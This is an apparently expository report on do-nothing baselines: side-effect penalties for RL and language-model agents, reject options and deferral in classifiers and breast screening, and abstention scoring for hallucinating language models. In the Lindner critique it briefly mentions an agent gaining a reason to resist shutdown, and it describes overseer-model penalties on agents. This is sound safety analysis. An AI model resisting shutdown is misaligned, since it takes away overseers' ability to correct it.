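The stepwise baseline removes every incentive for offsetting, but some offsetting is useful. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent should undo its own action by closing the door behind it.

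Suppose the penalty for a broken vase is 10 points, and closing the door takes an extra step that loses the agent 1 point. When an agent using the stepwise baseline with rollouts opens the door, it simulates doing nothing afterwards. The vase breaks in the simulation, so the agent loses 10 points, whether or not it goes on to close the door. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gets no further penalty for walking away.

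| | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction baseline with rollouts | −10 | −11 |
| Inaction baseline | −10 | −1 |

The agent leaves the door open under the stepwise baseline and closes it under the inaction baseline. (If the measure also penalises changes for the better, closing the door under the stepwise baseline brings a penalty of −21, because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken.) The inaction baseline leads to the right behaviour with the door but the wrong behaviour with the vase on the belt, and the stepwise baseline does the opposite.

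Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by asking whether the effect is part of the task. The rescue is meant to keep the vase intact, so the agent should leave it that way. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should undo its effects. They suggest using the inaction baseline and designing the task reward so that the agent gains by preserving the task's results. In the earlier example, the designer could give 5 points for every step on which the vase is off the belt, instead of 50 points once. Leaving the vase safe then earns 5 − β per step, which is worthwhile for any β below 5.

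Lindner and colleagues object to this for three reasons. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after the job is done has a reason to resist being switched off. The last objection seems the most serious, since it brings back a problem that impact measures were supposed to reduce. They suggest using a causal graph of the environment, a map of what affects what, so that the agent could undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. This approach requires somebody to have the graph, and Lindner and colleagues don't know how to extend the approach to tasks without a clear goal state.

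### Paying for future tasks

In the same paper, Krakovna and colleagues derive a penalty from the simpler idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later. An agent that breaks a vase, for example, can't later put flowers in it. The agent therefore earns extra reward for leaving the world in a state from which it could complete a randomly chosen future task.

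By itself, this reward brings back interference, since the agent can't do anything with sushi that somebody has eaten. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also run an imaginary agent that did nothing during the first task. If a future task would take n steps from the real agent's state and n′ steps from the imaginary agent's, and nothing in the environment is random, the real agent's credit for it is

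min(γ^n, γ^n′)

The agent earns no extra reward for making a task easier than it would have been under inaction, and loses some for making it harder. The comparison leaves out any task that could not have been completed if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, without randomness, no policy can earn more of this extra reward than doing nothing, so the reward gives the agent no reason to interfere.

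In experiments, an agent that used exact calculations interfered with the sushi once per episode, and adding the imaginary agent stopped this entirely. When a neural network approximated the calculations, adding the imaginary agent reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. The approximate version was less reliable at avoiding side effects. In a puzzle with three boxes, it caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. The exact version ran out of memory on that puzzle.

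Randomness makes the baseline harder to define. Suppose a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't interfere in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90%. The baseline has to match what would have happened on that particular occasion if the agent had done nothing. In a simulator, we can find this out by replaying the same random numbers with a passive agent, but we can't replay events in a real room.

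Naiff and Goel discuss the future inaction baseline, which avoids reconstructing the past by using the world in which the agent stops acting from now on. It has the same problem with a car approaching a bend, and the agent still has to look far enough ahead to catch delayed effects. They also describe a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a whole period and compares it with doing nothing for that period. A plan to open and then close the door leaves the vase intact, so it incurs no penalty for the vase. The agent also has no incentive to undo things it did long ago. This matters because people may rely on them. For example, a robot that built a footbridge last year shouldn't demolish it to get closer to a world without robots. However, unwanted offsetting can still occur within the chosen period.

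### The incentive to be passive

Lindner and colleagues' broadest objection concerns environments that are sensitive to small changes. If moving an arm alters the weather a month later, every action leads to a very different world from the one that follows a no-op, so every action is heavily penalised. A large penalty weight then makes the agent do nothing, while a weight small enough to let it act may be too weak to prevent real damage. Better prediction makes this worse, because the agent foresees more of the differences.

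Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) had anticipated this problem in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. Their baseline is a world in which nobody successfully switched the AI on. They imagine an AI that starts only if a signal gets through a wire, part of which runs through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI should keep the world where the signal gets through similar to the world where the gas blocks it. Unlike a baseline of constant no-ops, this one counts the effects of the AI's mere presence, such as a silent chatbot displacing staff. But people in the world where the signal is blocked would probably notice the failure and try to switch the AI on again, so the definition needs further adjustments to exclude that.

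To ignore trivial differences, they describe each world by the values V of millions or billions of coarse facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is the largest difference in probability for any combination of values:

penalty = max |P(V given X) − P(V given ¬X)|

Because this compares probabilities rather than two particular histories, unpredictable effects largely cancel out. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and then decides an election in Alice's favour. The AI couldn't have predicted this, so its estimate of Alice's chances is about the same given X or ¬X, and the breakfast counts as low impact. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues thought this approach was promising but knew of no method that implemented it.

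Even with a good measure of side effects, the designer has to find the right weight, λ, for the penalty. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent becomes passive and never finishes its task if λ is above 1. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty is therefore λ, and the net reward is 1 − λ.

A designer could start with a penalty weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the designer could pass through a million harmless settings and then jump straight to a dangerous one. For example, suppose a modest plan is worth 1 point and has an impact of 10, while a destructive plan is worth 6 points and has an impact of 50. At a weight of 0.2, both plans score below zero, so the AI does nothing. At 0.11, the modest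 plan scores −0.1 and the destructive plan 0.5. The destructive plan stays ahead at every lower weight, so the AI doesn't choose the modest plan at any weight.

Armstrong and Levinstein recommend capping the task reward, which solves the problem in this example. If no plan can earn more than 1 point, the modest plan always beats the destructive one, and the AI chooses it once the weight falls below 0.1. Their deeper worry is that a safe weight may not exist, because even the news that an AI did something could change the course of politics or research.

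One proposal is to exempt the effects people want from the penalty. In one scheme, two AIs help aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each calculates one coordinate and takes into account only worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. In reality both are on, and the laser hits. The scheme is ingenious, but it works only if neither AI finds out about the other.

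Sometimes a penalty measures the wrong thing, and changing its weight doesn't help. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. A higher weight shuts the plant down and a lower one allows more waste, but neither makes the agent distinguish harmful waste from harmless waste.

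### Recent work and language-model agents

Researchers still use the stepwise baseline, though recent experiments show what it leaves out. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses grid worlds based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Its side-effect penalty uses random auxiliary goals and counts only losses.

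In one of these worlds, a vat with a person inside stands on the shortest route to the goal. An agent with no penalty rescued the person in 98.7% of episodes because the vat was in its way. With the side-effect penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. A no-op leaves the person in the vat, so the agent is penalised for smashing the vat but not for leaving the person inside. The penalty discouraged harm but gave the agent no reason to help, so Tong and colleagues added a separate reward for improving the trapped person's prospects. The agent estimates those prospects by applying its own auxiliary goals to the person's position. With this reward, the rescue rate rose to 99.8%.

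The approach has also reached language-model agents. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the attainable utility penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. The main agent gives each possible action a a score U(a), and overseer i gives it a score q_i(a). The system picks the action with the highest value of

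U(a) − λ × Σ |q_i(a) − q_i(baseline action)|

This approach doesn't require a simulator or retraining the main model. The overseers don't have to agree on the best action, because the penalty is large whenever their scores for an action differ a lot from their scores for the baseline.

The method also adjusts the weight as the agent works. After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

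new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

The user chooses α, the acceptable average loss, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α at 0.10 and η at 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless actions therefore cancel out one harmful action, which steers the agent towards a rate of one harmful action in ten.

Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers for concerns such as honesty and fairness. These are the averages for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps:

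| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the baseline action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates were fairly close to their targets. At the 15% target, the agent earned about as much as it did without a penalty, with roughly 40% fewer violations. At the 5% target, its lead over the baseline was small compared with the variation between runs.

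Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss after T actions is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀) ÷ η + 1) ÷ T

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ* is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline action. If λ* were 0.8, an agent that started at 0 with η at 0.1 would have a guaranteed limit of 14% after 100 actions with a 5% target. The extra 9 points shrink as the agent continues. A limit on the average is little protection against a single catastrophic action, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge, and the system can adjust the weight properly only if it finds out about harm reasonably soon.

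The proof also assumes that the baseline action causes no loss. The games have no explicit no-op, so Overman and Bayati used the available action with the fewest violations and counted only violations beyond that minimum. The baseline scores 0% by definition, even when every option does some harm. As with Chen's safe defaults, someone has to identify a suitable baseline action for each situation, which is easy for an email but much harder for a fast-moving car.

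## Pricing abstention in classifiers

Doing nothing is easier to define for a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) than for a car or a robot. The classifier declines to label a case and passes it to a fallback, usually a person. Engineers call this the reject option. Once someone sets a penalty for rejecting a case, simple arithmetic determines when the classifier should answer.

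### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the rule at the Burroughs Corporation while studying machines that read printed characters. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) assigned separate costs to correct readings, errors and rejections, and looked for the policy with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs d. If the classifier's best guess has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average. Answering is therefore cheaper than rejecting when

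1 − p < d, which means p > 1 − d

If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, d = 0.1 for abstaining, and 0 for a correct answer, the classifier should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Scoring rules that let a language model say "I don't know" use the same arithmetic, as does the net benefit measure in medicine.

When correct answers also cost something, Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, gives

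d = (cost of rejection − cost of correct answer) ÷ (cost of error − cost of correct answer)

If a correct answer costs $1 to process, a rejection $4 and an error $31, then d, the extra cost of a rejection divided by the extra cost of an error, is 3 ÷ 30, or 0.1. The price of a rejection can also differ from case to case, as it does in the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023).

The do-nothing agent rejects every case, so the bar is its loss of d per case. Chow's 1957 paper splits the expected loss of any policy into the loss from rejecting everything and an adjustable remainder, and proves that the remainder is never positive under the best policy. That policy chooses the smaller of 1 − p, the expected loss from classifying, and d, the loss from rejecting, so its expected loss never exceeds d. A classifier that follows this rule with accurate probabilities therefore can't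 do worse on average than the do-nothing agent, but real classifiers have only estimates of those probabilities, so they lack this guarantee.

### A thousand cases

Here is an invented classifier with 1,000 cases and d at 0.1:

| Policy | Errors | Rejections | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Answer everything, 88% correct | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Answer the 800 clearest cases, 95% correct, and reject the rest | 40 | 200 | 60 |

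The classifier is 88% accurate, but using it to answer every case is worse than doing nothing. The third policy uses the same classifier but rejects the 200 unclear cases, which halves the total loss. Those cases contain 80 of the 120 errors, so answering them incurs an average loss of 0.4 each, four times the loss from rejecting them.

The best of the three policies depends on d, the penalty for each rejection. Rejecting everything has the lowest total penalty if d is below 0.05, and answering everything has the lowest if d is above 0.4. For example, when d is 0.02, the do-nothing agent's total penalty is 20 and the third policy's is 44.

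The third policy may still answer too often. Chow's rule applies to each case separately, and an average accuracy of 95% can hide cases that would be better rejected. If the classifier gets only 85 of the least clear 100 right, answering those adds 15 to the total, while rejecting them would add 10. Rejecting them as well would lower the total to 55.

### Coverage and risk

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) named this approach selective classification and described its central problem as a trade-off between risk and coverage. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. In the third policy above, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 5%. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both, and plotting one against the other at every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.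 *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied selective classification to modern image classifiers.

If φ is the coverage and r the selective risk, the average cost per case is φ × r + (1 − φ) × d. Subtracting this from d, the cost of rejecting everything, gives

saving over doing nothing = φ × (d − r)

A selective classifier therefore beats doing nothing exactly when its selective risk is below d, no matter how few cases it answers. On a chart of risk against coverage, the do-nothing bar is a horizontal line at height d.

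Developers who don't know d often set a maximum risk and have the classifier answer as many cases as possible, or set a minimum coverage and have it make as few errors as possible. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both approaches. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method takes the first, using labelled examples to find a threshold that meets the user's target risk with high probability. This is useful when a regulator has set a maximum error rate, but a target risk above d would put the classifier below the bar.

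Comparing two classifiers is harder, because their curves can cross. In this invented example, Y is the classifier from the previous table:

| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk of X | 0% | 1% | 4% | 9% | 14% | 5.6% |
| Selective risk of Y | 4% | 4% | 4.5% | 5% | 12% | 5.9% |

X makes no errors at 20% coverage, but Y is far better at 80%, so a comparison at a single point can favour either one. The area under the curve, which *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) calls a standard way to compare models, is roughly the average in the last column, and it favours X. But it gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including those that nobody would choose. With d at 0.1, the lowest loss X can achieve on 1,000 cases is 64, against 60 for Y. With d at 0.02, X can beat doing nothing by 4 points, while Y does no better than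 doing nothing at any of these levels.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) finds that no existing summary measure, including this area, meets its requirements. One problem is that a confident error counts again at every lower level of coverage, where it makes up a larger share of the remaining answers. The paper's replacement measures errors as a share of all cases rather than answered cases, and can leave out irrelevant parts of the curve. This seems better for comparing methods in general. A buyer who knows d can compare costs directly instead of using the area.

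### When the fallback makes mistakes

Chow's d is a fixed price, but a person who receives a rejected case may also get it wrong. Madras and colleagues, in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), developed an approach called learning to defer, in which the system takes account of how the person will decide. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the cost of deferring a case as

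α × (1 if the expert is wrong, otherwise 0) + β

where α is the cost of an expert's error and β is the fee for consulting the expert. If α is 1, β is 0.02 and the expert gets 8% of cases wrong, the average price is 0.10, as in the earlier example. But the average isn't enough to decide which cases to defer. The following table splits the same 1,000 cases into clear and unclear ones, with two experts who each make 80 errors in total:

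| | Classifier | Expert who errs equally often on both | Expert who errs mostly on unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 800 clear cases | 40 | 64 + 16 = 80 | 20 + 16 = 36 |
| Cost of 200 unclear cases | 80 | 16 + 4 = 20 | 60 + 4 = 64 |
| Cost of handling everything alone | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| Classifier takes clear cases, expert takes the rest | – | 60 | 104 |

With the first expert, deferring the unclear cases costs 60, as before. The second expert struggles with the same cases as the classifier but costs slightly less on the clear ones. The combined system then costs 104, which is 4 more than leaving every case with the expert. A developer who knew only that d averages 0.1 would expect to save 40.

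A system therefore has to learn where the expert is better, as well as where the classifier is weak. Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), showed how to do this using only samples of the expert's past decisions. They train a classifier together with a "rejector" that decides whether the classifier or the expert takes each case. The combined error count is hard to optimise directly because it isn't smooth, so they use a smooth substitute and prove that minimising it leads to the best policy, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Later work extends the theory to several experts and, in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), to experts who vary.

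### Deferral in breast screening

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested deferral on past mammograms from the German screening programme. Their AI system gives each exam a score between 0 and 1. It reports exams below a lower threshold as normal and flags those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and everything in between goes to a radiologist. The researchers set the thresholds on one set of exams and tested them on others, including 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two screening sites that the system had never encountered. These are the results for those two sites:

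| Who decides | Cancers detected (sensitivity) | Healthy women cleared (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, with no AI | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI for confident cases, radiologist for the rest | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The first row is the do-nothing bar, since an AI that referred every exam would leave the radiologist's results unchanged. The AI alone falls below this bar on both measures but exceeds it on both when it can defer to the radiologist. It also correctly cleared 63.0% of exams without a radiologist. With a different pair of thresholds, the system detected 6.1 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist but cleared 2.4 points fewer of the healthy women. With another pair, it cleared 2.5 points more of the healthy women with no significant change in cancers detected.

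This was a simulation in which every confident AI decision was final. The researchers counted only cancers that screening had found, so the results can't show whether the AI would catch cancers that the programme's two radiologists had both missed. Vara, the company that developed the system, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023) introduces CoDoC, a separate deferral system for an existing diagnostic AI that cannot be modified. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate, for every possible score, whether the AI or the clinician is the better choice.

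Leibig and colleagues searched directly for the thresholds that worked best on past cases. CoDoC smooths its estimates first, so a few unusual cases don't determine the thresholds. The two methods gave nearly identical results with plenty of data, but CoDoC did better on an American dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

Its main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. British practice is already demanding, with two readers for each exam and sometimes a third to settle disagreements. It detected 67.6% of the cancers and cleared 96.1% of healthy women. (The detection rate is lower than in the German study partly because it includes cancers found long after the exam.) CoDoC, deferring to the same readers, had two settings:

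- One detected 68.3% of cancers and cleared 96.9% of healthy women.
- The other detected 71.0% of cancers and cleared 95.1% of healthy women.

The first setting beats current practice on both measures, and CoDoC cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per exam. Dvijotham and colleagues call the second setting's specificity "non-inferior", but they allowed a margin of five percentage points. In a group of this size, the second setting would find about 14 more cancers and recall about 250 more healthy women. Whether that clears the bar depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm.

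### When deferral has nothing to offer

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, where doctors use them to decide who needs a laboratory test for tuberculosis. Deferring some cases to a radiologist reduced false positives by 5% to 15% without a significant loss of sensitivity for three of five commercial AI systems, but didn't help with the other two.

To find out why, the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases and letting it defer in up to ten separate ranges of the confidence score. Even then it could hardly improve on the two AI systems, so no rule based on the confidence score would have done much better with more data. These two systems were the most accurate of the five, and well ahead of the radiologists. Radiologists couldn't reliably get the systems' uncertain cases right, so deferring to them wasn't worth it.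 Any hospital could usefully run this check before paying people to review uncertain cases.

### From simulation to use

The CoDoC results also came from old records, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as "hypothetical" when announcing them. In later work on a similar approach, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI was better at diagnosing early liver fibrosis. Combining the two reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%.

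The most important follow-up, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), compared screening with and without Vara's system among 463,094 women in the German screening programme. The system used the same combination of normal labels and warnings. Screening with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3). This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, but radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed. Radiologists still made the final decisions, so the study supports using AI to sort and warn but doesn't test whether it is safe to leave the confident cases to the AI alone.

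### Overconfidence and shifted data

Chow's guarantee fails when the confidence scores are wrong. Suppose a classifier reports 95% confidence on 100 cases but gets only 80 right. With d at 0.1, answering them gives a total loss of 20, while rejecting them would have given a loss of 10. Underconfidence is less serious. It makes a classifier reject cases it should have answered, but the cases it does answer are even more likely to be right than its scores indicate, so it can't do worse than rejecting every case.

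Small errors in a classifier's probability estimates matter only if they move an estimate across the threshold for answering. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when the penalty for abstaining, d, is 0.2, it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 88% or above 96%, because the classifier should answer either way. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the errors are larger, Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions, and proposes a separate threshold for each category.

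An evaluator can detect overconfidence by grouping answered cases by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its actual accuracy. This requires cases with known answers. Without them, an evaluator can estimate the number of errors by adding up 1 − p over all the cases, where p is the classifier's confidence in its answer, but this relies on the confidence scores being accurate. Fukunaga and Kessell (1972), in *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions*, tried this method in simulations where the classifier had to estimate its probabilities from limited data. The results drastically underestimated the real errors because the method used the same faulty probabilities as the classifier.

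Data can also change after the threshold is set. Leibig and colleagues chose a threshold at which their AI alone would detect as many cancers as a radiologist. At the two new screening sites, it detected 2.6 percentage points fewer of the cancers than the radiologist. In another test, Dvijotham and colleagues gave a diagnostic AI mammograms from an unfamiliar American population, and its accuracy dropped noticeably. They left the AI unchanged and retuned CoDoC on local cases. The combination then detected 8.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the AI alone and 6.9 points more than the radiologists, with no significant loss of specificity.

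A sudden rise in rejections is a helpful sign of shifted data, because it means the classifier's confidence has fallen along with its accuracy. The danger is that accuracy falls while the rejection rate stays the same. To detect that, someone has to keep checking a random sample of the answered cases, and in cancer screening the true answer may not be known for years.

### An overloaded fallback

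The loss from each rejection can rise with the number of rejections. In the first example, the classifier rejected 200 cases at a loss of 0.1 each. Suppose the company has cut its review team so far that the remaining staff rush, and delays and mistakes raise the loss to 0.3 per rejected case. The rejections then add 60 instead of 20, and the total loss rises to 100. The classifier performs as before, but the company is no better off than when the full team handled every case.

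This problem appears in waiting times and in the error rate on deferred cases, which a risk-coverage curve doesn't include. A better deferral rule can reduce the load. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, compared two methods for diagnosing fluid around the lungs. Both reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.96, but one deferred 69% of patients and the other 36%. In a hospital with 1,000 such patients, the second method would require 330 fewer human assessments.

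### Who benefits from abstention

An average can also hide a group for whom abstention helps little or even makes the answers worse. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets in which a clue usually points to the right answer but sometimes misleads. In one set of chest X-rays, most patients with fluid around the lungs already have a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who most need a diagnosis.

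As the models answered fewer cases, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. The group with the lowest accuracy at the start often didn't share in the improvement. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the task was to identify hair colour, its accuracy fell, because the model was most confident about this group when it was wrong. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of all cases had these effects:

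| Group | Accuracy when answering everything | Accuracy when answering half |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy | 65% | 75% |
| Second lowest | 77% | 95% |

Both groups gained, but the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. With d at 0.1, answering every case would be worse than doing nothing for either group. Abstention lowers the second group's error rate to 5%, which clears the bar, but the first group's is still 25%, so the people in that group would be better off if the model rejected all their cases.

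Evaluators can find this problem by drawing a separate curve for each group, if they know who belongs to which. Jones and colleagues partly fixed it with a training method that makes accuracy similar across groups before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. However, the method needs group labels during training, which developers often don't have.

The two breast-screening studies are fairly reassuring across subgroups, with one exception. Leibig and colleagues found no subgroup in which deferral significantly reduced the share of cancers detected. CoDoC improved on the human reader in most groups by age and breast density. For women over 70, though, the diagnostic AI alone cleared significantly fewer healthy women than the reader. CoDoC deferred more of these women's exams, without access to their ages, and recovered much of the loss, but it still didn't outperform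 the reader.

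## Scoring language models that decline to answer

A language model can abstain by saying "I don't know", but most tests don't reward this. They award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with only a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so a model should always guess. The do-nothing agent scores 0, the same as a model that gets every question wrong, so no model can fall below the bar.

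*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that right-or-wrong grading is one reason models still hallucinate, meaning that they state falsehoods confidently. The paper proves that under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined use right-or-wrong grading. The tenth, WildBench, gives marks out of ten, but its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

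A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| Do-nothing agent | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

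o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. A penalty of just 0.09 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, as in the last column, both models score below the do-nothing agent. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's original lead came from guessing more often.

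Some of these errors start early in training, when a model learns to predict text. According to Kalai and colleagues' analysis, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage, even if the data contains no mistakes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that hallucinations are still not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is unsure. A program that looks up answers in a small database and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. The do-nothing agent would never hallucinate either, so a low hallucination rate means little unless we also know how many questions the model answered.

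### The penalty for a wrong answer

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p) × L from answering. This is more than 0 when

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. Solving for L gives the penalty that produces any threshold we want:

L = t ÷ (1 − t)

| Threshold t | Penalty L |
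|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

For example, at a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the later version.) This scoring rule is Chow's rule again, with 1 − t as the loss for a rejection.

An evaluator can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering is then worth p and abstaining is worth t, so the model should again answer only when p is above t. To convert a score s on this scale to the penalty scale, calculate (s − t) ÷ (1 − t). The do-nothing agent moves from 0 to t, which makes the bar easier to miss. Here are four invented results on 100 questions with t at 0.75:

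| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average with a penalty of 3 | Average with 0.75 for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing agent | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| Answers most questions | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Answers about half | 50 | 5 | 45 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

A score of 0.70 on that scale is worse than answering nothing, though it looks respectable. The third system ties with the do-nothing agent because exactly 75% of its answers are right.

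Penalties for wrong answers are common in human exams, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also suggest adding them to the main benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore. They suggest stating the penalty in each question so that one model can adapt to both high and low penalties. If the penalty is hidden, no single model is best, because a cautious model scores better when the penalty is high and a bold one when it is low.

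### Four models under a stated rule

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models. They also tested a simple way of reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges its two answers to be inconsistent. Each cell shows the score without this check and then with it:

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
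|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy but raises its penalised score. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. This result is fairly good evidence for the paper's main argument, although it covers only one test and one method.

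All four models beat the do-nothing agent at a penalty of 1, even without the check. Without it, all four scored below the agent at penalties of 3 and 9. Difficult questions alone can't explain these low scores, because Chow's guarantee holds however hard the questions are. The models must have been overconfident, failed to apply the rule, or both. They responded to the rule to some extent, since they generally abstained more as the threshold rose.

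### AA-Omniscience

The best-known test with a penalty is AA-Omniscience, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its first version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that were hard for leading models. Models answer without any tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score is

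100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

This is a penalty of 1, so the threshold is 50%. Abstentions and partially correct answers count as 0.

In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. Jackson and colleagues noted that a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth. They called this a limitation of the score but said it rarely matters in practice, because even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

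A model that never answers would rank fourth, which is a limitation if the purpose is to rank models by usefulness. But the score also reflects wrong answers, which the accuracy ranking hid. GPT-5 at its high setting tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but it answered incorrectly on 81% of the questions it didn't get right. That is about 49% of the whole test, so its score is about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got slightly fewer right, 36%, but only about 31% wrong, so its score is about 5.

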